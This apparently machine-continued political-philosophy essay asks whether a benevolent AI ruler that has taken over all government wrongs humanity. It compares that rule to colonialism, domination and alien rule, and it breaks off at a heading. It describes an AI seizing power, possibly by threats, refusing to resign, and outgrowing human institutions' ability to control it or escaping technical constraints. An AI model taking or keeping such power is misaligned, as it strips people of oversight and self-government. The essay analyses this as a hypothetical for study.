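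Instrumentalists can deny that a perfect colony would be wrong. Laura Valentini, whom Renzo is answering, holds that colonialism was wrong only because of the crimes colonisers typically committed. People's reactions to a perfect colony may also be less reliable than they feel. Empires often claimed to rule for their subjects' good, and the claim was so often false that people have learned to distrust it. Someone who condemns the perfect colony may therefore not be imagining it as perfect. The same doubt applies to anyone who recoils from a perfect AI ruler, so critics of both need to explain what makes such rule wrong.

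### A vote in another people's state

Governing people well from outside may still wrong them by denying them the vote. Stilz considers the argument that this brands them as inferior or suggests that their interests matter less. She then describes a colony where everyone can vote. In her example, France overthrows Libya's dictator, Muammar Qaddafi, in 2011, annexes the country, governs it justly and gives every Libyan the same political rights as every French citizen. Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have a claim to their own state. A referendum in France and Libya combined would not help, because French voters could decide the result on their own.

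Ireland elected members to the British House of Commons from 1801 until its independence in 1922, and France gave Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s. Yet people at the time widely regarded both countries' independence as a just cause.

This argument counts more directly against the AI than against France, because the AI gives nobody a vote. But the argument is also somewhat weaker when everyone lacks a vote. An Algerian without a vote could see that the law ranked him below a French settler. Dorota doesn't rank below any other person, so if losing her vote marks her as inferior, it can only be to the AI.

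### Makers and takers

Stilz thinks people relate to their institutions in two ways. They are "takers", who benefit from good institutions and suffer under bad ones. They are also "makers", who have an interest in creating those institutions together. Instrumentalists consider people only as takers. Stilz's alternative, which she calls the associative view, runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens keep a state going together, by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with its officials.
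2. If most of them do this willingly, and their basic rights are secure, the state is their joint creation.
3. People who value this cooperation have an interest in living under institutions they have created together, apart from any benefits those institutions provide.
4. An outsider that replaces the institutions therefore damages this interest, however well it governs.

The first premise draws on Kutz's account of how people act together. The second requires basic rights because people who support a state out of fear or indoctrination have not really made it theirs. To explain the third, Stilz quotes a remark, attributed to Albert Einstein, that his relationship with the state was like one with a life insurance company. Einstein would not have minded if an equally just foreign power had taken over. Stilz thinks most citizens would mind, even if they rarely think about politics. As a professor,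 she would likewise feel disrespected if the dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even if the dean appointed the candidate she preferred.

This example comes close to supporting the argument, because the professor gets the result she wanted and still has a complaint. If people valued their countries' institutions in the same way, the AI harmed one of their interests as soon as it took over, however much it improved their health and income.

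But the complaint might not last. In 1893 a group of American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Over the following decades the planters lost their political power and discrimination against Hawaiians lessened. By Stilz's account, 93 percent of voters eventually supported statehood. She thinks this removed any reason to restore Hawaii's independence. She also accepts that people can authentically support a state that is not fully democratic, as long as they are free to form and express dissenting views. Dorota has that freedom. So if nearly everyone approved of the AI's rule after fifty years, that rule might be legitimate on the associative view.

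One reply is that approving of a state is different from making it. A human government collapses if enough people stop cooperating, so citizens who support it also sustain it. Even the gentlest AI ruler would need hardly anything from anyone. People who approved of it would be like satisfied customers of Einstein's insurance company, with no part in making it. In human states, approving and making usually go together, so Stilz does not have to choose between them. In the AI case, a defender of self-rule does have to choose, and should choose making.

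How the AI came to power also matters on this view. Stilz imagines a woman whose husband was once an alcoholic but is now sober and loving. She may reasonably be unable to value the marriage because of what happened earlier. If the AI took power by threatening people, they might reasonably never accept it, even if it never threatened anyone again. If it took over gradually as ministries handed it their work, people would have less to resent about its past.

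### Whose decisions they are

Lea Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) also explains why colonialism is wrong without relying on its atrocities. She argues that colonisers wrong people by forcing them into a political association on terms that are neither equal nor reciprocal, whether or not the colonisers also took land that belonged to somebody else.

Renzo reports an objection to the part of her account that concerns consent. Algerians did not consent to French rule, but neither did most French citizens. He suggests the difference is that most Algerians rejected membership of the French state, while most French people supported it. He still thinks this fails as an account of colonialism, since it also covers Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which people do not usually call colonial. This matters little for the AI case, because a wrong that colonialism shares with annexation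 is still a wrong, and the AI may commit it against anyone it rules against their will.

Renzo's own account begins with people's interest in deciding things together. He and his wife, for example, want to choose together how to raise their children. If an outsider forced a choice on them, Renzo would have a complaint even if he had been arguing for that choice, because he wanted the family to decide.

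Renzo thinks members of a political community can have a similar interest in its decisions. A community meets what he calls the agency condition, and so can act as a group, if its members cooperate through shared institutions. To govern itself, it must also meet the authorship condition, which requires that its decisions come only from its members. A person in a coma cannot act at all, whereas a person under hypnosis acts but carries out someone else's decisions. Renzo thinks a colony is like the hypnotised person, because its people still obey laws, pay taxes and run offices, but the colonial power determines the laws.

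An outsider can violate a people's authorship of their laws by controlling only part of the lawmaking. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, set up a system of local government under traditional leaders. He said he wanted the inhabitants to begin taking part in governing their country. Renzo argues that even if the system had worked as Cameron hoped, the laws would have come partly from Britain. By the same reasoning, an AI that let parliaments draft laws and then rewrote a few clauses would still wrong people.

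Under the benevolent AI ruler, no human institution decides anything, so humanity is closer to the coma than to hypnosis. The AI has ended people's own collective decisions without giving them a part in anyone else's. In this respect, humanity is worse off than the people of Crimea, whom Russia treats as ordinary citizens and who can therefore vote in Russian elections, however flawed.

Giving back the vote might not be enough to restore authorship. In the late nineteenth century, France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who converted to Christianity and adopted French customs. Renzo thinks their political choices were still not fully their own, because France had imposed the values behind those choices. An AI that reopened the parliaments but quietly shaped what voters wanted would do something similar.

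The comparison with hypnosis also makes the wrong look more serious than it is. Weltman (2019), in *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels*, objects to another of Renzo's arguments on the grounds that the analogy between individual and group self-determination also points to crucial differences between them. One such difference is that Dorota, unlike someone under hypnosis, still controls her own mind. She decides where to work, what to read and what to think of the AI, but she has lost the chance to contribute to decisions that she never made alone.

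Renzo accepts that a wrong to the community reduces to wrongs to its members, so a reductivist could accept his account. He also holds that people who are not committed to deciding things with their fellow citizens do not suffer this wrong. The AI might therefore wrong Dorota, who cared about her council, but not a neighbour who never wanted to take part in politics.

### Freedom that somebody else provides

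John Stuart Mill gave a more practical reason why a people should free itself. In "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859), he argued that foreigners should not normally rescue a people from its own tyrants. He thought free institutions last only where people care enough about freedom to work and take risks for it. People come to care that much by struggling for freedom, so it will not last if others hand it to them. Renzo's *Revolution and Intervention* begins from a related belief about war. Many people think that victims of "ordinary oppression", which falls short of atrocities such as genocide, may rebel, but that foreign armies may not intervene for them.

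Mill's claim has exceptions. Democracy has lasted in western Germany and Japan, where the Allies helped to rebuild it after 1945. And his essay concerns outsiders who give people political freedom, whereas the AI gives them good government without political freedom.

Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) describes a ruler closer to the AI, a despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages everything well. Mill asked what sort of people the despot's subjects would become. He thought they would become passive, because few people think hard about public questions when their conclusions make no difference. Dorota has her choir and her boatbuilding, so she need not become passive in general, but she might stop thinking about taxes and schools. After a few generations, perhaps nobody would know how to run a country.

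The loss of political skill would be real, but it does not show that people can have a complaint when they are no worse off. If political skill is part of a good life, losing it makes people worse off unless the AI makes up for it. If it is only a means to other things, it matters mainly if the AI fails, which the example rules out.

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, also made an exception for peoples he regarded as barbarous. He defended despotism over them, provided that it aimed to improve them. A sufficiently advanced AI might think of all humans as Mill thought of Indians. His exception could justify rule by an AI that was preparing people to govern themselves, but not by one that intended to rule forever.

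### Power that is never used

Philip Pettit's objection does not depend on whether people value self-government. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody dominates her. Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is ever used. Applied to the AI, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere in her choices at will and she has no control over how it does so.
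2. It makes no difference whether the agent does interfere, or how likely it is to.
3. People have a claim not to be dominated, even if they are otherwise well off.
4. The AI can interfere in anyone's choices at will, and nobody controls how it does so.

If these are true, the AI wrongs everyone it governs.

Pettit supports the second premise with the example of a slave whose kindly master never beats her, gives her orders or stops her from going where she likes. She is still unfree, because she acts with his permission, which he could withdraw at any time. Flattering him into leaving her alone would not make her free.

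Dorota's rights have the same weakness. She can publish rude letters about the ruler because it lets her. A democratic majority could also take away her right to publish, but she would have a say in whether it did. This is why Pettit does not think every government dominates its people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his view as being that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them only if they share equally in control over those in power.

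Matthew Kramer's gentle giant is a counterexample to the second premise. The giant is so much bigger, stronger and cleverer than his neighbours that he could easily make himself their master, but he has no wish to and goes to live alone in the hills. On Pettit's account he seems to dominate them all, though he never does anything to anyone. Kramer thinks a person's freedom depends on what others are likely to prevent her from doing, and the giant is very unlikely to prevent anything. Kramer can still explain why the slaves of kind masters were usually unfree. A real master would probably step in if his slave became insolent or tried to leave, so she had to keep him happy.

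Dorota does not have to please the AI. On Kramer's account, its unused powers therefore barely reduce her freedom, but its refusal to let any council make laws does reduce it.

The master also differs from the giant in having a legal right to control his slave, and officials will bring her back if she runs away, whereas the giant has only his strength. Renzo similarly says that a country that secretly bribes or blackmails another's government has not made it a colony, because colonial rule also requires legal authority. The AI makes the law, so in this respect it is more like the master. Someone who thinks the giant wrongs nobody can still object to the AI, on the narrower ground that nobody should have authority over people who cannot hold them to account.

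A defender of the AI might also question the fourth premise. A kindly master could have a change of heart, but perhaps engineers built the AI so that it could never want to mistreat anyone, in which case it may not be able to interfere at will. The people it governs would still have no control over it, much as if they lived under an excellent constitution that they could never amend.

### Whether a machine can be a person's superior

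Niko Kolodny gives a different account of what is wrong with the kindly master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to be inferior to another person in a social hierarchy. A person may be inferior because someone else has more power or authority over her, or because others regard her as the lesser. Other facts can make a hierarchy less objectionable. An employee takes orders from her boss, but she can resign, and outside work they are equals. A slave cannot leave and is her master's inferior everywhere.

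This account fits colonialism well. Stilz observes that colonisers set themselves apart as a superior class, and that this was one source of their subjects' lasting alienation. But Kolodny objects to inferiority to another natural person, meaning an individual human rather than an organisation. He objects to subjection to a state only if it places some people below others. Nobody under the AI is politically subject to another human. Its rule might reduce inequality, since billionaires and party leaders lose their political influence along with everyone else.

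Whether inferiority to an AI is the same wrong depends partly on what the AI is. If it is a machine with no point of view, there is nobody for Dorota to be inferior to, and depending on it is no more humiliating than depending on the weather. If the AI is a person with the same moral status as a human, the claim seems to apply, because it should not matter what one's superior is made of. If the AI is a person with a higher moral status than ours, the question is harder. Religious people who accept God's authority do not usually find it degrading, but they believe that God is entitled to rule them, and the AI's intelligence does not show that it has such a right.

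Dorota might answer that it is demeaning to take orders from anything that acts on its own plans, whether or not it is a person. But if she objects because she can't overrule the orders, her complaint is again about domination, and if she objects because she took no part in making them, it is about authorship. She could make either complaint even if the AI didn't rank above her.

Kolodny's account therefore weakens the comparison with colonialism. If people object to a rich country's harmless annexation of a poor one largely because it sets one people above another, they have a weaker case for objecting to an AI. Rule by an AI would not set one people above another, which was one of the things that people most resented about empire.

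### An AI that could rule but does not

Suppose the AI dissolved its government and returned every power to human institutions, but remained as capable as before. If the ability to rule is enough for domination, the AI would still dominate people. Rost's analysis suggests that no institution could prevent this.

Rost considers an AI that is far more capable than any human institution and has limited constitutional authority, for instance to check whether countries are complying with a treaty. Humans keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He finds that this arrangement fails four of six requirements that people normally apply to unelected bodies, for reasons that better technology alone would not fix. He thinks better institutions might help with two of these failures. Courts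 could enforce the limits of the AI's authority, and several AIs could check one another so that not everything depended on one. He thinks the other two failures, which concern non-domination and whether people can follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, require new political theory.

His argument about domination begins with how people control powerful institutions now. Legislators can see whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, question its officials and change its mandate. If an institution has too much power, they can reform it. All of this requires legislators to understand enough to judge what the institution is doing. If an AI understood far more than they did, they might not know when to override it, and it might be able to stop them if they tried. They would have a legal power to dismiss it that they could not use in practice. Reforming the institution would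 not help, because the AI's power would come from its greater ability, not from the institution's design.

The weak step in the argument is the inference from greater ability to an uncontrolled power to interfere. An AI could understand trade and epidemics better than any government without having any way to cut off the electricity. Rost considers whether the AI might be unable to escape its constraints, but says this would contradict the assumption that it is so capable. That seems too quick, because his definition requires the AI to be better than humans across a broad range of matters relevant to government, and an AI could meet it without being able to escape every system people build to contain it. He also discusses technical constraints that might hold however intelligent the AI was, though he says nobody has demonstrated them at that level of intelligence. Whether a very capable AI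 dominates people may therefore depend partly on whether engineers can build such constraints.

Rost also considers the objection that an AI was bound to fail his requirements because they come from democratic and republican theory. He replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the requirements. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the test is not set up to fail every institution, but it gives instrumentalists no reason to accept the test, since they think results are what matter.

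Pettit's definition of domination is narrower than the giant example suggests. He requires a capacity that is more or less ready for use. Someone with musical talent who has never touched a piano has the potential to play, but can't play yet. By this definition, an AI that handed back the government but kept control of the power stations would still dominate people, while one that would need years to gain control of anything would not. Without some such limit, domination would be everywhere, since enough of Dorota's neighbours could always gang up on her.

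If the AI keeps a power that it could use at any time, ending its rule does not end the domination. People would also have to disable the AI or find a reliable way to control it. On Renzo's account, by contrast, people would be governing themselves again once their institutions made the decisions and the AI did not interfere. A republican could therefore think that a resistance movement had failed even if it restored every parliament in the world. She might also have to say that people had a complaint against an AI that had never governed anyone. This is easier to accept if the complaint entitles them only to demand safeguards, and not to destroy the AI because of what it could do.

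### How serious the wrong is

Pettit's account implies that the AI wrongs everyone, including people who are better off and happy with it. On Stilz's and Renzo's accounts, people who valued governing themselves together have a complaint, and on Ypi's account, so do people whom the AI rules without their agreement. None of these complaints depends on a loss of welfare. Mill's complaint depends at least partly on such a loss, and on an instrumentalist account no one has a complaint. On Kolodny's account, people have a complaint only if an AI can be their superior in the way that another human can.

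None of this settles whether the wrong is serious enough to justify force. Stilz says her argument does not imply a unilateral right to claim territory by force. She thinks a group that has fair treatment and the vote but remains alienated from its state has a claim that can justify imposing at least moderate burdens on others, though perhaps not very heavy ones. People under the AI have no vote, so their claim is stronger, but this falls far short of showing that it is strong enough to justify killing.

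Renzo says that people have a "vital interest" in choosing how to shape their lives, alone and with others. His examples include choosing a career and deciding how to raise one's children. In the debate about self-defence, a "vital interest" is one that people may kill to protect, but Renzo does not use the term that way. If an official forced Renzo's children into a school that he and his wife had rejected, the official would wrong both parents, but they would not be justified in shooting the official.

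In another paper, Renzo discusses wars against attackers who want control over what he calls political goods. These include a country's institutions, territory and natural resources, and the power to impose values on its people, according to King's College London's *Professor Massimo Renzo on Political Self-Determination and Wars of National Defense* (2019). The benevolent ruler takes control of the institutions but does not impose its values or take resources for itself, so people have fewer of these goods to defend against it.

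The comparison with slavery better supports using force. Most people think that a slave may kill even a kindly master if she has no other way to become free. If the AI's subjects were in the same position, they could presumably do the same to whoever was keeping them there. But a slave's master owns her, and the law will help him sell her or her children. The AI could do equally terrible things to Dorota, but it claims no such right over her, and it upholds laws that protect her from anyone who does. If the mere ability to do terrible things justified killing, the giant's neighbours would be justified in killing him too.

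A slave can also kill her master without harming anyone else, but Rodin points out that those who wage a war of national defence must justify harming three groups: the enemy's soldiers, civilians, and the people the war is meant to benefit. In a war against the AI, the civilians and the intended beneficiaries would largely be the same people. Many of them would not want the benefit, and those who died would not have lost their right to life.

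The wrong therefore seems serious enough to justify imposing some burdens on people who prefer the AI's rule, but not killing innocent people to end that rule. The case for lethal force is stronger against someone who knowingly helps impose the AI's rule on an unwilling population, because he may be liable to some harm. But these accounts do not show that he is liable to be killed, since the comparison that best supports killing him is with slavery, and Dorota is not a slave.

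## Whether humanity is a people with a claim to rule itself

Hawaii was a kingdom with its own courts and constitution before the planters overthrew it, whereas humanity has never had a single government. The AI took power from nearly two hundred states, many of which gave their people little say, so it isn't obvious that humanity as a whole ever held the power the AI now has.

Ivor Jennings, a constitutional lawyer who advised several countries as they left the British Empire, remarked in *The Approach to Self-Government* (1956) that the people can't decide anything until somebody decides who the people are. Under the AI, who counts as the people would affect what it takes to satisfy their claim to self-rule. The AI could satisfy a claim held by the Poles by reopening the Polish parliament, but reopening every parliament in the world might not satisfy a claim held by humanity as a whole.

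### Four candidates

Humanity might be a group agent, which is the most demanding conception of a group that has rights. A group agent needs a way of reaching decisions, and humanity barely has one. Only governments vote at the United Nations. Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and any of five states can block Security Council resolutions.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity". They define this as the set of every individual's considered preferences among possible futures, and represent it as a table with one row per person. They admit that reaching a single decision from this table requires a rule for combining the rows, and they take no firm position on which rule is right.

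The choice of rule can settle the outcome. Suppose people have to choose between ending the AI's rule, sharing power with it and leaving it in charge, and that they rank the options as follows:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | End its rule | Share power | Leave it in charge |
| 35% | Leave it in charge | Share power | End its rule |
| 25% | Share power | Leave it in charge | End its rule |

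The same preferences can produce three different results, depending on the voting rule. If the option with the most first choices wins, humanity ends the AI's rule. If the top two options go to a run-off, the AI stays in charge by 60 to 40. If people vote on each pair of options, sharing power beats ending the AI's rule by 60 to 40 and beats leaving it in charge by 65 to 35. Unless people agree much more than this, there is no fact about what humanity wants until it has adopted a voting rule. Humanity therefore can't be a group agent yet, so the AI can't have destroyed such an agent by taking over, though it did destroy many smaller group agents.

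On a looser view, humanity might be a people because its members keep certain institutions going together, as Stilz and Renzo think the members of a political community do. For example, countries have exchanged letters under a common postal treaty since 1874, and health workers around the world had eradicated smallpox by 1980. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

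But governments made most of these arrangements, and many of those governments were not accountable to their people. Renzo also requires members to be committed to deciding things together. Dorota, for example, has used the international post all her life without thinking that she and a farmer in Bolivia were running it together. On this view, humanity may have a claim to keep running the few things it already ran, which is much less than a claim to govern the world.

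Alternatively, humanity may be many separate peoples rather than one. The AI would then have wronged the Poles, the Ghanaians and the Japanese separately, though in the same way. This view is the easiest to defend because these peoples have the shared institutions that humanity as a whole lacks. Anyone who already thinks a country may resist annexation can apply that belief to each country.

However, this candidate supports a narrower claim than defenders of human self-rule usually want, because a people's claim covers mainly its own affairs. If the AI returned power to every parliament but kept control of the oceans, the climate and peace between states, each people would have recovered most of what it had a claim to, though a country such as Poland would still have lost its say in treaties and control of its army. The claim would also vary from place to place. The Kurds, for example, had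 no state for the AI to take. They might have a claim to one, but they had the same claim against Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and the AI may treat them better than those states did.

The last candidate is everyone affected by a common power. Many democratic theorists think people should have a say in decisions that affect them, or at least in those they have to obey. The wider version is hard to apply in ordinary politics. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that it would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision could affect almost anyone. Konya and colleagues avoid this by matching the group to the system. They think a local government should follow the will of the people it affects, and that only something that affects everyone, such as the United Nations or a superintelligent AI,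 should follow the will of all humanity.

Both versions of the principle include everyone under the AI, since its rules affect everyone and everyone has to obey them. Humanity therefore counts as one group on this account, without needing a common history or loyalty. The account also suits a reductivist, because each person's claim to a say is her own. But the group would exist only because a single power governs everyone. If the AI replaced itself with two hundred separate machines, each governing one country, there would be two hundred groups, each with its own claim. The principle also supports only a claim to a say in how a power governs, which doesn't establish that humans should govern alone.

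### Whether one ruler can make one people

Colonial rule sometimes created the people that later demanded independence. Before the Dutch came, nobody governed the islands that are now Indonesia as one country, and their inhabitants spoke hundreds of languages. In 1928 young nationalists at a congress pledged themselves to one homeland, one nation and one language, and in 1945 nationalist leaders declared independence. Benedict Anderson, in *Imagined Communities* (1983), traced this sense of nationhood partly to colonial schools, where pupils from different islands met and learned the same lessons.

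When the Dutch conquered the sultanates and chiefdoms that became Indonesia, the Indonesians did not yet exist as a people, so the Dutch could not have taken independence from them. But by 1945 the Dutch were wronging the Indonesians by refusing to leave. So a people can have a claim to rule itself even if it never has before. Similarly, the AI might not have wronged humanity as a group when it took over, but might come to wrong it by staying.

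Living under one ruler doesn't always make subjects into a people. British India split into India and Pakistan at independence, and Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971. The Dutch governed western New Guinea as part of the East Indies, but many Papuans there have never accepted that they belong to Indonesia. Prisoners in the same jail share a governor and many complaints without being a people.

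A benevolent AI would give humans less reason to unite than most empires gave their subjects. Indonesians could see that Dutch settlers had better schools, jobs and legal rights, and this showed them how much they had in common with one another. Nobody would have that experience under the AI. But after a century of living under the same laws and paying into the same funds, humans would have far more in common than ever before. On Stilz's view, this would make them a people only if they had helped to make those institutions, and they would have done very little. They might still become a people by acting together against the AI's rule, for instance by organising a petition with three billion signatures.

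### What humanity would lose

A group without common institutions can still have power. By one test, humanity is in control if anything it unanimously chose would happen, within the limits of physics. Humanity passed this test before the AI took over. If every person on Earth had decided to close the coal mines, the mines would have closed, because the miners, owners, police and ministers would all have been part of that decision. Under the AI's rule, the AI could refuse to resign even if all eight billion people wanted it to.

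In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales calls this loss disenfranchisement and distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves. The benevolent ruler disenfranchises people without incapacitating them. Bales defines disenfranchisement as ruling out every kind of central human influence over civilisation, including that of a single dictator. He notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control.

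The same distinction shows a weakness in the unanimity test. If one man ruled the whole world, humanity would still pass, because a unanimous choice would include his. A stricter test is what would happen if everyone except the rulers agreed. Many dictatorships would pass even this test, since a dictator can't arrest anybody if all his soldiers and police refuse to help. David Hume observed in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so even despots depend on opinion. An AI that commanded its own machines could be the first ruler that didn't depend on the opinion of those it governed.

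The obvious objection is that billions of people never agree on anything, so a power that depends on their agreement is worth little. Majorities do exist, but even in democracies they often fail to get what they want. If most Poles wanted a company to shut down a data centre, they could not simply force it to, because the company has property rights and could go to court.

They could probably succeed if enough of them cared about it for long enough. In Poland, for example, two-thirds of the lower house of parliament and a majority of the upper house can amend the constitution. When a large majority fails for years, it is usually because richer or better-connected people block it. That is a serious complaint about how humans share power, but it doesn't show that humans as a whole have none.

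It is more useful to ask how many people would have to agree to get their way. Under the AI, no number would be enough, whereas in a democracy somewhat more than half of the voters can usually change the government, and a larger majority can change the constitution. In a dictatorship it takes more people and more courage. The Polish trade union Solidarity had about ten million members in 1981, when the communist government imposed martial law and suppressed it. Eight years later the government had to negotiate with Solidarity and then lost an election to it.

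This also answers an argument made by a reader of a pro-handoff essay from Forethought, a research organisation. The reader points out that one person's influence on the government of a large country is close to zero, so the main advantage of democracy over dictatorship may be that it governs better. Dorota's vote in a national election almost never matters, but thirty million Polish votes together decide who governs. If the same number of people objected to the AI, they would together have no more power than Dorota alone.

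The loss is not the same for everyone. Suppose Murat, a bus mechanic, lived under a dictator who censored the newspapers and jailed his critics. The AI has removed the dictator, and Murat can now say what he likes. Dorota has lost a vote and a seat on a council, while Murat has lost only the chance that his country would one day have become a democracy. That was a real loss if a revolution was close, but a very small one if the regime was secure. Another reader of the Forethought essay goes further, saying that the vast majority of people are already cut off from political power and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent emperor.

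Murat still has a complaint, though it is different from Dorota's. The AI denies him a vote, as the dictator did before it. Indonesians had never voted for their own government before 1945 either, and nobody thinks this gave the Dutch a right to stay.

Whether the loss is permanent matters too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive and prosper. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent when people lose any realistic way of getting their influence back. Delegating decisions to AI, even a great many of them, is not enough, because people may still be able to replace the AI or revise the arrangement. In the benevolent ruler case, people have already lost the power to dismiss the AI, but if it has promised to leave in twenty years, Murat can expect to vote eventually.

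### Williams's aliens

Some people would say that votes and institutions are irrelevant, and that humans may resist the AI simply because they are human. Bernard Williams (2006) comes close to this view in *The Human Prejudice*, where he answers the philosopher Peter Singer, who regards special concern for our own species as a prejudice like racism.

Williams agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks they matter to one another and that this needs no further support. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Singer would rather base our concern on characteristics such as self-awareness. Williams asks why those characteristics should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human counts too, since we also value that. If they count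 because the world is better for containing them, Singer's side is relying on the idea of cosmic importance that Williams rejects.

Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. The aliens have found that they need to be in charge and that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Humans divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters' slogan is "Defend humanity". The resisters appeal to loyalty to their own group, and Williams compares them to Basque separatists. He thinks people already rely on this kind of loyalty whenever they treat someone's being human as a reason to help.

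Williams then supposes that the collaborators accept only moral principles that humans and aliens could share. If the aliens know from long experience that human prejudices cause injustice, the collaborators should agree to give them up. But the aliens might also conclude that the prejudices are incurable, and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. The collaborators might then have to agree to humanity's removal too. If they were reluctant, they could not be sure their reluctance wasn't just another prejudice. Williams says the only question left is which side you are on.

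In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) quotes Singer's reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. If there really were no alternative, he thinks people should reject the instinct to side with their own species, just as they should with their own race or country.

Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objects that species membership is arbitrary. He thinks it is a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, neither of which has moral weight. In his view, people really value characteristics such as consciousness and rationality. He still allows people to resist the aliens out of self-interest, though he suggests that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau answers that this changes the subject. Williams asked whether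 someone who relies only on universal principles could morally justify resistance, and Savulescu answers that people may sometimes put themselves before morality.

Grau also thinks Savulescu has the wrong idea of what a human being is. He argues that people had a concept of humanity long before they knew about chromosomes, and that this older concept is the one that matters in ethics. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu. Grau claims only that being human can count morally. He leaves open when it counts and how much, so his defence of Williams does not show that being human could justify a war.

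Singer and Savulescu have a better objection to another part of Williams's essay. Some utilitarians judge actions by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thinks anyone who truly felt all that suffering would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that an ideal observer would take in happiness too. Grau suggests that a sane, decent person could not bear to take in so much suffering, even with the happiness added. Grau may well be right, but whether a person could bear to know all the facts is a separate question from what those facts give us reason to do.

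The choice Williams offers is also too narrow. A person can reject loyalty to her species and still tell the aliens that they may not kill innocent people, however much good it would do. Rational aliens could accept that principle, and it would protect them as well. Williams says that universal principles would not necessarily favour the collaborators, because they might not tell two very different species how to live together. The best the two species could do might be to agree not to attack each other and keep their distance.

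### Loyalty to a species and a claim to govern

The second step of the example threatens people's survival, so resistance is much easier to justify there than against the benevolent AI. Reductivists already allow people to kill to avoid extermination. The first step is closer to the AI's rule, but the aliens still change people's culture and beliefs, which the AI leaves alone. Someone who would certainly fight Williams's aliens may therefore have no reason to fight the AI.

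Loyalty to humanity does not settle who should govern it. A Basque may love the Basque language, teach it to her children and still vote to stay in Spain because she thinks Basques do better there. In the same way, a person devoted to humanity might welcome the AI because it ended famine and war. The collaborators Williams describes need not be traitors, and people on both sides could claim to be defending humanity.

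A political claim also has to give the other side a reason to give way. Dorota's love of Gdańsk explains why she wants it to govern itself, but it gives a stranger no reason to allow that. If she says instead that people who have to obey laws should have a say in making them, she gives a reason the AI could recognise, and one that would apply equally to aliens living under human rule.

Williams's resisters may not want to offer such a reason. Discussing aliens who want to eat us, Williams says it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that against an attacking tiger he defends himself, not his right. That makes sense when the alternative is being eaten, but it is a much less convincing justification for harming the clerks and engineers who work for the AI, who are human too and have not attacked anyone.

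### AI systems as members

So far we have treated the AI as an outsider, like the Dutch in Indonesia. But it may be able to suffer, or have interests and projects of its own, so that people could wrong it. If so, it is less clearly an outsider.

Savulescu asks what we would do if we learned that half of the human population was made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks hardly anyone would mind, and concludes that species does not matter. Grau replies that the example shows only that the scientific notion of a species carries no moral weight, since both halves of the population would still be human in the ordinary sense. On either view, being made of silicon does not exclude anyone from membership in the people. But an AI system with no human body or childhood would probably not be human even in the ordinary sense, so it would need some other basis for membership.

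Moral standing alone does not give someone a claim to share in ruling a place. A tourist in Gdańsk has the same right to life as a resident, but she can't vote for the district council. Her claim would be stronger if she stayed for good. Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a country that brings in guest workers, governs them and depends on their labour must let them become citizens. AI systems that had moral standing, lived permanently under human laws and did much of a country's work would have a similar case. They would be affected by the common power and would help keep the common institutions going. If those things make humanity a people, they would also make these systems part of it.

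Renzo's authorship condition requires a community's decisions to come only from its members. If the AI ruler is a member, people can no longer object that their laws come from outside. But membership would give the AI a right to only one share of power, and it has taken all of it. Julius Caesar was a Roman, but that did not entitle him to rule Rome alone. People would then have the complaint that citizens have against a dictator, rather than the one that colonies have against an empire. Other AI systems living under the ruler might have the same complaint and might join the human resistance.

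Membership for AI systems would also make it harder to say what the resistance should try to restore. If they all had votes, they could soon outnumber humans, and the second Forethought reader doubts that humans would notice any difference between being ruled by a single AI and being outvoted in a republic that was 99 per cent AI. There would be some difference, because Dorota could stand for office in the republic, and when AI members disagreed among themselves she could win a vote by persuading some of them. If they always voted together, she would have no more influence than she has now.

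According to another comment on the same essay, states and companies could create millions of digital voters to support their own interests, because they can rewrite an AI system's values in a way they can't rewrite a person's. This is a good reason to deny a vote to any system whose owner controls its opinions, but it would not justify excluding a system that could form its own opinions and that nobody could alter against its will.

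If humans became a permanent minority, they would be in much the same position as the Libyans in Stilz's example, who in her view have a claim to their own state even though they can vote in the French one. By the same reasoning, humans might claim certain territories or decisions for themselves, but they could not claim the right to govern the AI systems.

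## The case for accepting the better ruler

Human self-government also affects those who have no say in it. Parliaments help to decide how pigs, hens and people born in 2150 will live, though none of them has a vote. If some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, parliaments will decide about them too. These effects on outsiders may count in the AI's favour.

### Adelstein's argument for handoff

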